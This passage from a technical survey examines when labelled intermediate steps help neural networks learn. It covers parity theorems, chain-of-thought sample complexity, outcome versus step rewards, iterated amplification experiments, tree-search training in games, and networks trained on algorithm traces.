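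However, an overseer rarely labels the output of every gate. Suppose the labels in the 32-bit task give the running parity only after every fourth bit that counts. The final step then combines five of 35 earlier values, which gives 324,632 candidate combinations instead of about a thousand. The difficulty depends on the size of the largest step without a label inside it. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a constant number of labels, rather than one that grows with d, could bring a similar advantage.

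They also trained a Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on strings of 8 to 256 bits. It learned the 32-bit task easily with the labelled steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) similarly proved that a one-layer Transformer can learn parity in a single gradient update if it gets step labels and teacher forcing. It can also learn efficiently without teacher forcing if it uses extra data to check its own intermediate results.

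The negative result for parity covers only gradient descent on the full average error. Wies and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can learn parities from specially constructed starting weights. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that ordinary training with stochastic gradient descent can also learn sparse parities from final labels, in tasks such as three bits out of 50, where there are only 19,600 candidates. In one construction, no single layer could represent the parity and training layer by layer gave a gradient of zero, but training all the layers together worked. Gradient descent can therefore build useful unlabelled intermediate results, as long as the signal is not too weak.

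### How many examples full chains save

Other theorems concern the number of examples needed rather than gradient descent. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) models the learner as a rule f that maps a text to the next token. Applying the rule T times gives a chain of T tokens, the last of which is the answer. The training data contain either only the prompts and answers or the complete chains, but error is measured only on the answer. The sample complexity is the number of examples that guarantees an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

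The number of examples a learner needs depends on how flexible the class of possible rules is. For yes-or-no rules, one measure of flexibility is the VC dimension D, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. Joshi and colleagues proved that for chains of T tokens, learning from answers alone may require a number of examples proportional to D · T, while learning from complete chains requires at most about D · log T. For any D and T, there is a class for which any learner given fewer than DT/2 answers has, with probability at least 0.8, an error of at least 25%. With D = 10 and chains of 1,000 tokens, DT/2 is 5,000. Complete chains help because the rule is the same at every step, so one chain of 1,000 tokens contains 1,000 worked examples of it.

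For a finite class the advantage can disappear. If the class contains |F| rules, then

$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\big(\log|F| + \log(1/\delta)\big)$$

examples are enough, with or without the chains, however long the chains are. Every real network belongs to a finite class, since its weights have finite precision. If its VC dimension is about as large as its number of weights, complete chains improve this guarantee by a factor that depends on the bits per weight and not by a factor of T. The computational advantage is more robust. Joshi and colleagues show that if an algorithm can efficiently fit the rule to single tokens, it can also efficiently fit it to complete chains, whereas fitting answers alone may remain intractable.

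Three papers from 2026 settle how the number of examples needed depends on chain length. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) removes the length from the bound for complete chains but adds another factor that can be exponential in D. For answers alone, the number of examples can grow with length at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class of rules. Labelling the steps of a long chain may therefore reduce the number of examples by a factor of T, by a factor of √T or hardly at all.

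Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, removed the extra factor and proved that learning a whole chain takes no more examples, up to a constant, than the worst case for learning a single token. The learner in that proof is far too slow to be practical, because it compares every chain that any rule in the class could produce. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reach the same rate for binary tokens with a practical method. They train several predictors on random resamples of the data and choose each token by majority vote. For chains of 1,000 tokens and δ = 0.05, the method needs 16 predictors. Most of the predictors are right at each step, but different ones may be wrong at different steps, so the majority can produce a correct chain even when no single predictor would.

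That last detail affects how far the theorem applies to ordinary training. Li also proved that choosing a single predictor only because it fits all the training chains can still require a number of examples that grows with log T. The results agree once the learning method is specified. Longer chains need not require more examples, but they may require slightly more for someone who trains one network. All three results assume that some rule in the class produced every training chain without error.

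### How much information the steps contain

These bounds describe worst cases over whole classes of rules and do not measure how informative a particular set of steps is. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, define a quantity that does. Let h* be the true rule, and call a rule h bad if its answers differ from those of h* on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The chain-of-thought information is

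$$I(\varepsilon) = \min_{\text{bad } h}\; -\log \Pr\big[h \text{ and } h^* \text{ give the same steps and the same answer}\big].$$

A bad rule is consistent with one random example with probability at most e^(−I), and with m independent examples with probability at most e^(−mI). Adding this up over a finite class H shows that

$$m = \frac{\log|H| + \log(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

examples are enough to eliminate every bad rule. Answers alone give the same formula with ε in place of I(ε). Suppose the closest bad rule gives a wrong answer on 1% of inputs but takes different steps on half of them. Then I is about 0.69 instead of 0.01, and one example with steps is worth about 69 without them. Altabaa and colleagues also prove a lower bound of log(1/δ)/I(ε) examples, so the quantity isn't just an artefact of the proof.

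Labelled steps add nothing when they are unrelated to the answer, and one example is enough when a single chain reveals the whole rule. If the class contains a rule that produces both the steps and the answers, labelled steps cannot increase the number of examples needed, because I(ε) is never smaller than ε.

By this measure, step labels add no value for parity, even though they let gradient descent learn it. Two different parities disagree on half of all strings, so answers alone have an information value of log 2, or about 0.69. Adding the running parities as labels does not raise this value. If a second rule replaces one of the positions that count in the true parity with its neighbour, the two rules produce the same running parities whenever those two bits are equal, which is half the time, so the information value is again log 2. The benefit of the labels in this example is almost entirely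 in optimisation, which a theory that counts only examples does not capture.

### When rewards for the outcome are nearly enough

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare how well two records of the same past attempts can be used to evaluate a new reinforcement learning policy (a way of choosing steps). One record lists a reward for each of the H steps, and the other lists only the total reward.

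Their method for the second record fits a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the recorded totals, then passes those estimated rewards to any algorithm that needs step rewards. Errors in the estimates can cancel when they are summed. If the estimate is too high by one at the second step and too low by one at the fifth, every recorded total is still right, but a policy that keeps the second step and changes the fifth gets the wrong score.

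Whether this happens depends on coverage, a measure of how well the past attempts represent what the new policy will do. Let d^π(s, a) be the probability that the new policy π reaches situation s and takes step a there, and let d^off(s, a) be the same probability in the recorded data. The state-action coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

$$C = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\text{off}}(s,a)}.$$

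With n recorded totals, and a finite set of |R| candidate reward functions that includes the true one, the error in evaluating π is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The task length H enters only as a power, so outcome labels are nearly as good as step labels if C is small. This is because many attempts reach the same situation by different routes. If the estimated reward before that point were too high on some routes and too low on others, no single correction afterwards could make all the totals right. The error built up before a frequently visited situation must therefore be nearly the same on every route, which limits the error for policies that combine old beginnings with new endings.

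Some problems satisfy the condition easily. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the choices in past attempts were random, and earlier choices do not affect later situations. A policy that always takes one particular option then has C = 2. But its whole sequence of 20 choices appears on average only once in 1,048,576 attempts, and older analyses used that much larger number.

For language models, coverage of single steps amounts to coverage of whole sequences, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. This is because the situation a language model faces is the entire text so far, and only one route leads to each text. C in the example therefore becomes 1,048,576, and the theorem still holds but its guarantee is very weak. It is useful for written reasoning only if many different texts can count as the same situation.

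The theorem also requires step rewards that add up to the outcome. If each label records whether a step is valid, and the answer is right only when every step is, the sum can be high even when the answer is probably wrong. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a chain of 100 steps that are each right 99% of the time. Its expected score is 99 out of 100, but the whole chain is correct only about 37% of the time.

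Jia and colleagues also show how to obtain useful step rewards without anyone labelling steps. A policy finishes the task many times from just before a step and many times from just after it. The step's advantage is the average outcome from after the step minus the average outcome from before it. Maximising the sum of exact advantages leads to the same best policy as maximising the original reward, whichever policy finished the attempts. Rewarding each step with only the average outcome after it can lead to a worse policy.

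Two other papers show how far the near-equivalence extends. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds for learning from recorded attempts, in which using outcome labels instead of step labels adds one statistical factor of H. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a similarly small disadvantage for a learner that makes its own attempts, again under a coverage condition. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which outcome rewards are exponentially worse than step rewards, even though the learner knows in advance how its actions change the situation. The difficulty comes from the form of the reward, which is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of features. Step labels can therefore help enormously even when the chain is very short.

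### When long chains hide early mistakes

Emadi reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about outcome labels, and the difference comes from the assumptions. In his model each stage of a process blurs the distinction between good and bad earlier stages by a factor η < 1. The signal about step t in the final outcome then fades as η^(H−t). With n observed outcomes and an initial signal strength Δ², the number of stages over which the outcome is still informative is about

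$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\log(n\Delta^2)}{\log(1/\eta)}.$$

For a semiconductor line with η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 tested wafers, the horizon is 47 stages, so a 50-stage line needs at least one intermediate inspection. Doubling the number of wafers extends the horizon by only about four stages. With η = 0.90, the horizon is 72 stages and a final test is enough for the 50-stage line. If all stages weaken the signal equally, evenly spaced inspections are best, because the hardest step to judge is the one furthest from the next inspection.

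This does not contradict Jia and colleagues. Emadi notes that coverage in his setting gets exponentially worse with the length of the process, so their guarantee does not apply. His result depends on η, so chain length alone does not determine how much step labels are worth. Blurring makes sense where later steps can repair an early mistake or ruin a good start, as when a language model tries several continuations of varying quality. It need not occur in a parity chain. If one running parity is wrong and every later step is carried out correctly, the final answer is certain to be wrong, so η is 1 and there is no critical horizon.

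### What is lost when the steps are no longer written or supervised

Most of these theorems do not cover distillation in amplification, where the distilled learner has to answer in one call. The networks of Wies and colleagues and the chain learners of Joshi and colleagues still produce their steps at test time. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, examine what happens when training replaces written steps with latent ones and stops supervising them.

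They say that a target has order r if it depends jointly on r earlier values and on no smaller group of them. With every step written out, each label in a parity chain has order 2. If the lowest layer of steps disappears, the next layer has to combine four bits directly, and if two layers disappear, eight. For a simplified Transformer with one attention layer and a component tailored to parity, the gradient that points to the relevant values has size m^(−r), where m is the length of the context. The noise from n training examples is about 1/(m√n), so the signal stands out only if, apart from logarithmic factors,

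$$n \gtrsim m^{2(r-1)}.$$

With a context of 16, that is about 256 examples for order 2, nearly 17 million for order 4 and 7 × 10¹⁶ for order 8. These figures are for gradient descent on this network, although Li and colleagues call them a sample complexity, and Gaussian elimination would need a few dozen examples.

Adding latent steps alone doesn't remove the problem. A latent token that is a fixed learned vector carries no information about the input. A token computed from the network's activations could in principle hold the missing results, but without supervision nothing makes it do so, and the target keeps its high order. Li and colleagues therefore train latent tokens to match the missing steps. In their tests, this method kept accuracy close to that of written reasoning and ran 54.4 times as fast.

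A model can skip some intermediate steps without making the task much harder to learn. For example, it can go from "Louvre" to "Europe" without passing through Paris and France, because the direct association is easy to learn. Li and colleagues call such problems reducible and contrast them with arithmetic and logic, where the answer depends on all the inputs together.

Amplification may also avoid part of the difficulty by adding one layer of decomposition per round. If a network already computes the parity of each half of the relevant bits and keeps both results available in its activations, the next round's target has order 2, because it is the parity of those two results. The theorem does not establish that the network will keep them available, but it explains why training on sub-questions first could help even when nobody labels the steps of the harder question.

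### Learners with a method of their own

The chain theorems mostly do not cover a learner that finds a better sequence of steps than its overseer's. They assume that the class of rules contains one that produces the labelled chains, and they require the learner to fit those chains. Hanneke and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that their model allows only one correct output per prompt, and suggest that tasks with several valid proofs would need a more forgiving measure of error.

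The 2025 paper on chain-of-thought information addresses the mismatch. Suppose the learner's class contains a rule that gets every answer right but no rule that reproduces even one labelled chain. In the permutation example, this would be a network that can find the cycle and jump to the answer but cannot produce the overseer's intermediate numbers. Every rule then makes an error on every chain, so minimising chain errors cannot distinguish the perfect rule from a useless one. Altabaa and colleagues show that training on answers alone keeps its usual guarantee in this case. In general, step labels help if rules that fall short on the answers fall even further short on the chains.

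A large language model can usually produce both the overseer's steps and its own, so the result that labels never increase the number of examples needed usually applies to it. But that result covers only wrong answers, not the computation needed to produce right ones, so it leaves out the drawback of losing a faster method.

Step rewards allow more use of other methods, but when the data are recorded attempts, the coverage condition excludes many of these methods from the theorem's guarantee. If no past attempt used the cycle trick, then calculating C for a policy that uses it means dividing by a probability of zero, so C is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing for that policy. Better labels on the same attempts do not change this, because the missing information is about steps that do not appear in them.

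Training on outcomes can also make a model track the overseer's steps without any step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that reads a solution R, writes a thought Z and predicts whether the outcome D is correct. Let Y be the unseen labels of the individual steps. The information that Z carries about Y is at least the uncertainty about D given R, minus an allowance for prediction errors, minus the uncertainty about D that remains given both R and Y. If a shortcut can predict the outcome from R, the first term is small and the thought need not contain anything about the steps. In mathematics, the problem and its solution together determine whether the answer is right, so strictly speaking the first term is zero. The bound is then informative only if uncertainty means what a reader with limited computing power cannot work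 out.

Parity cannot test whether labels block a better method, because it leaves little room for improvement. Any correct method must use all 16 relevant bits, and the running parity combines them in 15 steps. The circuit theorem of Wies and colleagues also covers tasks with more room for improvement, and it applies equally to efficient and wasteful circuits. For example, a network learns to follow a permutation thirteen times if its labels are the gate outputs of a program that does so, and it learns to find the cycle first if the labels come from a program that works that way. The theorem guarantees only that the network learns the labelled method, and gives no reason to expect it to switch to the other.

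## Experiments that train on every question in a decomposition

Most of the theorems on labelled steps assume a learner that produces those steps on the way to its answer. The 2018 amplification experiments instead trained the learner on intermediate results as separate questions, mixed in with the harder questions they came from.

### Five tasks and a programmed overseer

Christiano and colleagues trained a new network for each of five tasks. In each task, the network receives a large set of facts, such as a permutation or a graph, and answers many questions about it.

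| Task | Question | How the overseer splits it | Calls to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does the k-th power of σ send x? | Two questions about a power half as large | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, in a list of definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | The value of y, the value of z, then a lookup of f | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the function's values add up to over all matching strings? | The same sum with the first star set to 0, then to 1 | 10,000 |
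| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | A point on the way to the labelled one, then that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y along one-way links? | The first point on the path, then the distance from there | 24,000 |

A hard-coded program played the overseer, so the experiments test whether the training loop works and not whether people can split up real problems. The last column counts how many times the experimenters consulted the program during training. A second network that imitates the program split the remaining questions.

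Problems started at size 8 and grew to size 64. The maximum size increased whenever the learner predicted at least 85% of the answers in its own training data. After each increase, half of the problems had the new maximum size and most of the rest were smaller. This curriculum is unrelated to decomposition, and supervised learning on the true answers also needed it.

Amplification needed at most modestly more training steps than that supervised baseline, and far less outside help. Supervised learning took tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification took 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the overseer. The second figure covers only the work that a human would have to supply. The learner in amplification still trained on tens of millions of answers or more, but the system generated them itself.

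Generating the training data took about as much computation as learning from it, which roughly doubled the total. Each answer required between three and ten calls to each of the two networks, and the learner then trained on that answer about ten times before discarding it. A machine running in parallel generated the data, so the elapsed time stayed the same.

For permutation powering, Christiano and colleagues also plotted accuracy by recursion depth, the number of times the overseer has to halve the power. At least in this task, the learner mastered sub-questions before the questions that depend on them. It learned squares and cubes first, since the overseer can work them out by lookup without the learner's help, and then each greater depth in turn. The learner was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. The amplified system, in turn, was a little less accurate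 at each depth than the learner was one level down, because it needed several correct sub-answers at once. Accuracy dropped whenever the problems got bigger and then recovered.

### Sub-questions without their parents

That order of learning depends on how the experimenters chose questions. Christiano and colleagues picked one of five bands with equal probability (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63) and then a power within the band, so a sixth power comes up twice as often as a thirteenth. Halving a power moves it down exactly one band, so every sub-question is also a likely question. If they had drawn powers evenly from 2 to 63, more than half of the questions would have concerned powers of 32 or above, and only 3% would have concerned squares and cubes.

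The learner therefore trains constantly on intermediate results, but only as answers to separate questions, never as steps in answering the parent question. However, the network answers all questions from a shared encoding. Six layers encode the permutation before any question arrives, and three more use that encoding to answer each question separately. Training on sixth powers can therefore indirectly affect how the network computes thirteenth powers by changing the encoding, but whether it did is unknown.

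The 2018 experiments include no run that isolates the value of training on sub-questions. They only compare amplified answers with true answers, which varies the source of the labels. Removing sub-questions from the training data in amplification wouldn't isolate it either, because the learner would then give the overseer bad sub-answers, making the labels wrong. A clean test has to use true labels and train one network on only hard questions and another on both hard and easy ones.

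Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, ran a test of this kind on a related task. The learner has to apply a chain of permutations to an element x:

$$f(\sigma, x) = (\sigma_k \circ \pi_k \circ \cdots \circ \sigma_1 \circ \pi_1)(x).$$

The permutations σ₁ to σₖ appear in the input and change from example to example, while π₁ to πₖ stay fixed and never appear, so the network has to infer them from the answers. A standard Transformer trained only on chains with k = 4 failed to learn. Another succeeded after training on 100,000 examples drawn evenly from chains with k = 1, 2 and 4.

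Wang and colleagues also proved a general version. With N elements and only full-length chains to learn from, any method that relies on noisy averages over the data (a common idealisation of gradient descent) needs either a number of examples or a running time that grows as N to a power proportional to k. Adding chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on reduces the requirement to about k⁴N⁶ examples. In the proof, the first layer learns single steps, and each later layer learns to join two chains of the length handled by the layer below. Until a layer works, it passes on no useful signal, so the next layer receives no gradient. The layers therefore learn in the same order whether the short chains come first or are mixed with the long ones, and either arrangement works.

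This is good evidence that sub-questions can help even when nothing links them to their parent questions, but it applies only partly to the 2018 tasks. The difficulty in Wang and colleagues' theorem comes from the hidden permutations, which short chains expose one at a time, whereas in permutation powering the input contains everything the learner needs. The simplified network in the proof also has a separate output for each chain length, tied to a particular layer. This design favours the halving method, which plain question-and-answer training does not, although the standard Transformer in the experiment had no such outputs.

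The task also cannot show whether sub-questions keep a network from finding a shortcut. Each link in the chain is a different random permutation, so the network cannot exploit cycles as it could if one permutation were repeated.

### An untested baseline, and the limits of a single call

In 2019 Evans and colleagues proposed an experiment that would have linked each sub-question to its parent question. It would have used a dataset of school mathematics problems. A 30-million-parameter Transformer trained only on the answers got 76% right on familiar kinds of problem and 50% on problems with quantities outside the training range. One example problem is to find the derivative of f at 1, where g(y) = y − 2 and f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³. A decomposition first rewrites f as 3x³ + x² − 2x, then differentiates it to get 9x² + 2x − 2, and finally substitutes 1 to get 9.

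Amplification would use such examples to teach a model how to split problems, while the proposed baseline would train an ordinary supervised model to output them along with its answers. Comparing the two would show how much of any gain comes from amplification and how much from simply seeing the steps. Evans and colleagues also asked how the choice of sub-problems to train on affects performance, which is the question that the 2018 experiments left open. They were not working on any of this themselves and published the plans to interest others. (Another of the plans concerned neural program interpreters, networks that learn to imitate a program's internal operations.)

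A later experiment tests part of the idea, on multiplication. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small two-layer Transformer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers in one go, without writing any working. Let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at zero, and let r be the carry. Each digit cₖ of the product comes from a running sum:

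$$\hat{c}_k = r_{k-1} + \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10.$$

For 12 × 34, the running sums are 8, then 6 + 4 = 10, then 3 + 1 = 4, where the 1 is carried from the 10. Their last digits, read from right to left, give 408.

The network got fewer than 1% of test problems completely right when it was trained on 80,800 products alone. It learned the digits at both ends of the product but never the four in the middle, and a twelve-layer network did no better. Bai and colleagues then added a second loss that penalised the network unless a linear readout could recover each running sum from its activations. Accuracy rose to 99% with the same two layers and no extra output.

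The intermediate steps greatly improved the learning signal, but the experiment differs somewhat from the 2019 baseline. The network encodes intermediate results instead of writing them out, and there is no amplified model to compare it with. Bai and colleagues also chose the running sum carefully, while studying a network that could already multiply. An overseer who splits 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 would supply different intermediate results, which might suit the network less well.

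A change of architecture might also partly replace the labels. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication is hard for Transformers because of how the calculation is laid out for the network, not because it combines digits that are far apart, and that a better layout would remove the difficulty. In the method taught at primary school, each step involves only two digits and a carry.

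Evans and colleagues had warned that a single call cannot in general replace an exponentially large tree of sub-questions. No choice of labels removes this limit. Multiplying two four-digit numbers is a milder case, with only sixteen products of single digits, but answer-only training still failed.

An approximation may still be useful. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, compresses an exponentially large game tree into one network. The network plays imperfectly but well by human standards, and much better when combined with search. Evans and colleagues suggested that a distilled learner could likewise answer directly when it is confident and decompose the question when it isn't, provided that its confidence reliably tracks its accuracy.

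### Updating the root or the whole game tree

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both train a network to match a slower search that uses the network, a method also known as expert iteration. Christiano and colleagues compare this family of methods, including amplification, to dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answer to every smaller problem it meets. In these methods, a neural network replaces the table of stored answers.

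However, AlphaZero trains only on positions that occur in the game, not on the many others it searches before each move. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) describes the training targets as the search's preferences among moves and the game's final result. One result per game gives little information about the value of positions, which can slow learning. The thousands of sub-results in the rest of the search tree go unused.

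Veness, Silver and colleagues (2009), in *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search*, measured what that waste costs in chess. Their program, Meep, scores a position s with an evaluation function H(s), a weighted sum of 1,812 features such as material and king safety. To choose a move it looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and passes the scores back up the tree on the assumption that each side picks its best option. This gives every position in the tree a search value V(s), which is usually better than H(s) because it looks further ahead. Training moves H towards V, and the algorithms differ in where they apply this correction:

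$$\text{RootStrap: } H(s_0) \to V(s_0) \qquad\quad \text{TreeStrap: } H(s) \to V(s) \text{ for every } s \text{ in the tree}$$

Here s₀ is the root, the position on the board.

Alpha-beta search saves computation by skipping positions that cannot affect the choice of move, so it often finds only an upper or lower bound on a position's value. TreeStrap also trains on these bounds. If a position is worth at most +1 and H gives it +3, training lowers the score. If H gives it −2, training leaves the score unchanged because it is within the bound.

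All versions started from random weights and learned by playing against themselves. Each had the same time per game, so time spent on updates reduced the time left for search. Veness and colleagues then ran a tournament of about 16,000 games. With alpha-beta search, TreeStrap reached a rating of 2157 and RootStrap 1362, on a scale that sets the untrained program at 250. With a gap of 795 rating points, the stronger player should win about 99% of the game points. TreeStrap still reached 1807 with a plain search that skips nothing and so searches less deeply. These ratings apply only within the tournament, but the self-taught TreeStrap program also played at the level of a weak master against mostly human opponents online.

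Veness and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the number of values in a search tree, which is often in the millions. RootStrap keeps only one of them. They also point to a mismatch between the positions used in training and those scored during search. Most positions in a search tree follow from moves that no sensible player would make, so they rarely occur in real games. The evaluation function still has to score them, and a badly wrong score can travel up the tree and change which move is chosen.

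The result does not hold for every kind of search. *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (Cohen-Solal, 2020) repeated the comparison with neural networks on nine board games, including Hex and Othello, with 48 hours of training for each version. The percentages below are average win rates against all the versions in the study.

| Experiment | Root positions only | Whole tree |
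|---|---|---|
| Chess, weighted sum, alpha-beta (rating) | 1362 | 2157 |
| Nine games, neural networks, alpha-beta (wins) | 38.5% | 70.7% |
| Nine games, neural networks, Monte Carlo tree search (wins) | 61.6% | 53.1% |

With alpha-beta, training on the whole tree was better than training on the root alone in all nine games. With Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising moves and averages the scores below them, training on the root alone was better in seven. A plausible explanation, which Cohen-Solal did not test, is label quality. Positions that Monte Carlo tree search has barely explored get values close to the network's own guess, and training a network on its own guesses teaches it little. Training on an overseer's sub-questions would likewise teach a model little if nobody had amplified the answers.

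A chess game tree and an overseer's decomposition are both trees, but they differ in the kinds of questions they contain and how the answers combine. Every question in a game tree has the same form ("how good is this position?"), and the rules determine exactly how the answers combine and what the final positions are worth. An overseer's sub-questions may differ in kind from the parent question, and combining their answers may take judgement. For example, a comparison of two transit designs may lead to a question about construction costs.

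The larger difference is that Meep keeps searching after training, so it needs good scores for the unusual positions in its tree, while a distilled learner answers the top question in one call. The learner needs accurate sub-answers during training, when the overseer relies on them, but afterwards they are useful only if someone asks for them or if learning them improved its answers to harder questions. The chess results therefore probably overstate how much whole-tree training would help a learner that answers in one call.

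The Meep experiments also do not show whether supervising the steps prevents a model from learning a better method. Meep evaluates every position with the same weighted sum of features, whatever its training targets, so it could not have learned a different procedure.

### Labelling the tree or copying the search

TreeStrap labels the positions in a search but does not train the evaluation function to reproduce the search. A language model can learn to reproduce a search by writing out each position that a search program visited, including dead ends. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with others trained only on correct solutions, which still include the steps along the successful path.

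One of their tasks was CountDown, a game of combining four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The models trained on full searches made mistakes on mostly the same problems as the program they had copied, but the models trained on solutions solved most problems within ten attempts, far fewer than the program needed. With a checker to pick out a correct attempt, the models trained on solutions were also more accurate for the same amount of test-time computation. Shortening the written search by one step, so that the models trained on searches had to do that step internally, removed most of this difference in accuracy. On hard Sudoku puzzles, however, training on full searches gave the better model.

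The CountDown result is direct evidence that copying an overseer's procedure can keep a learner from finding a more efficient one. Later training that favours efficiency can overcome this. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained Transformers on the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm. These models solved mazes better than larger models trained on solutions alone with ten times as much data. The researchers then had a model generate several searches per puzzle, and trained it on those that were shorter than the original and still ended in an optimal plan. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the model then used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A\* program it had first copied.

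## Experiments with networks trained on the traces of known algorithms

A computer can record every step of many algorithms, including A\*. Such a record, called a trace, resembles the transcript of an overseer who makes no mistakes and omits nothing. Since at least 2015, researchers have trained small networks on traces and compared them with similar networks trained only on inputs and final answers.

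### Learning programs from a few traces

*Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015) trained a recurrent network to carry out programs such as column addition and bubble sort. The network works on a scratch pad through movable pointers. To add 96 and 125, the program ADD first calls ADD1 on the rightmost column. ADD1 writes a 1 in the output row and calls CARRY, which records a 1 for the next column. ADD then calls LSHIFT, which moves the pointers one column to the left, and the cycle repeats.

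A trace lists all these calls in order. At each line, the network receives the digits under the pointers, the current program, and its arguments. It has to predict the next program, that program's arguments, and whether the current program has finished.

On arrays of 20 digits, the network sorted almost perfectly after training on 8 traces. An ordinary sequence model, trained to map unsorted arrays directly to sorted ones, needed more than 250 examples. However, the eight traces contain more labels in total than 250 sorted arrays do. This version of bubble sort makes 20 sweeps of 19 comparisons on 20 digits, and each comparison takes up at least five lines of the trace, so eight traces hold more than 15,000 labelled steps. The 250 sorted arrays hold only 5,000 output digits.

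Training on traces also helped the network handle larger inputs. After training on arrays of up to 20 digits, it could sort arrays of up to about 60, while the sequence model failed beyond 25. The difference was much smaller on addition. The network trained on traces saw numbers of up to 20 digits in training and could then add numbers with 3,000. A sequence model trained without labelled steps, on twice as many examples, got just past 2,000 digits once Reed and de Freitas lined up the digits by column and had it output each digit of the answer immediately. Much of the benefit on this task seems to come from making each step local, which a good layout can do without any labels.

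In the same work, Reed and de Freitas taught an already trained network a wasteful way to find the largest number in an array. In the traces, the program sorts the whole array and then reads the last element. For five numbers, this takes 20 comparisons when 4 would be enough. The network learned the method perfectly, but it had little chance to find a better one because its weights stayed frozen apart from the codes for the two new programs.

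How the steps are grouped can matter as much as whether the training data include them. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) kept the network's design and changed only the traces, so that programs call themselves. The network's memory starts blank at each call. In the original addition traces, a single call to ADD loops over all the columns, so the memory builds up and can come to depend on how many columns there are. In the recursive traces, ADD handles one column and then calls itself, so each call does the same small job however long the numbers are.

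| Task and training data | Test size | Looping traces | Recursive traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort, 100 traces of up to 2 numbers | 3 numbers | 6.7% | 100% |
| Bubble sort, 100 traces of up to 2 numbers | 90 numbers | 0% | 100% |
| Quicksort, 4 traces of 5 numbers | 11 numbers | 73.3% | 100% |
| Quicksort, 4 traces of 5 numbers | 70 numbers | 0% | 100% |
| Topological sort, 1 trace of 5 points | 70 points | 0% | 100% |

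For topological sort, which puts the points of a graph in an order that respects its one-way links, both kinds of trace contain the same basic operations and differ only in how these are grouped into calls. Bubble sort needed recursion in three places. With recursion in only one of them, accuracy was 23% on lists of three numbers and zero on lists of eight.

A recursive program has only a limited number of distinct situations to handle, so Cai and colleagues could test the network on all of them. They checked that it takes the same next step as the correct program in each one, which proves that it works on inputs of any length. A network that had found a better algorithm would fail this test, because its steps would differ from the program's.

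Developers now train language models on traces too. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on traces of more than 120 million Python functions. Experiments with small networks still give better evidence about the value of labelled steps, because researchers can train otherwise similar networks with and without those steps.

### Thirty algorithms with recorded hints

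Many of these comparisons use CLRS-30, a benchmark of 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. The algorithms cover sorting, searching, string matching, geometry and graph problems such as finding shortest paths. For each one, the benchmark supplies inputs, correct outputs and hints, which are the algorithm's recorded intermediate states. Each hint contains everything needed to work out the next one.

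The network treats every problem as a graph, so in sorting each number in the array becomes a node. Bubble sort compares neighbouring numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Its hint records the current order and which two numbers come next for comparison. Suppose the array is 2, 1, 3 and the hint points to the first two positions. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, describe one pass through the loop, known as encode-process-decode:

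1. Small encoder networks turn the numbers and the current hint into a vector of activations for each node.
2. A larger network, the processor, passes messages between the nodes and updates their vectors.
3. Small decoder networks read the next hint from the updated vectors. Here the correct hint gives the order 1, 2, 3 and points to the second and third positions.

The predicted hint then goes back to the encoders, and the loop repeats with the same weights. After the last step, another decoder reads the answer, in which each number points to the one before it in sorted order. Ordinary hint supervision penalises errors in the answer and in the hint at every step *t*:

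$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \sum_t \mathcal{L}^{(t)}_{\text{hint}}.$$

This loss has the same form as the one Fan and colleagues used to tie a language model's activations to written steps. Training without hints uses only the first term. At test time, neither kind of network receives recorded hints.

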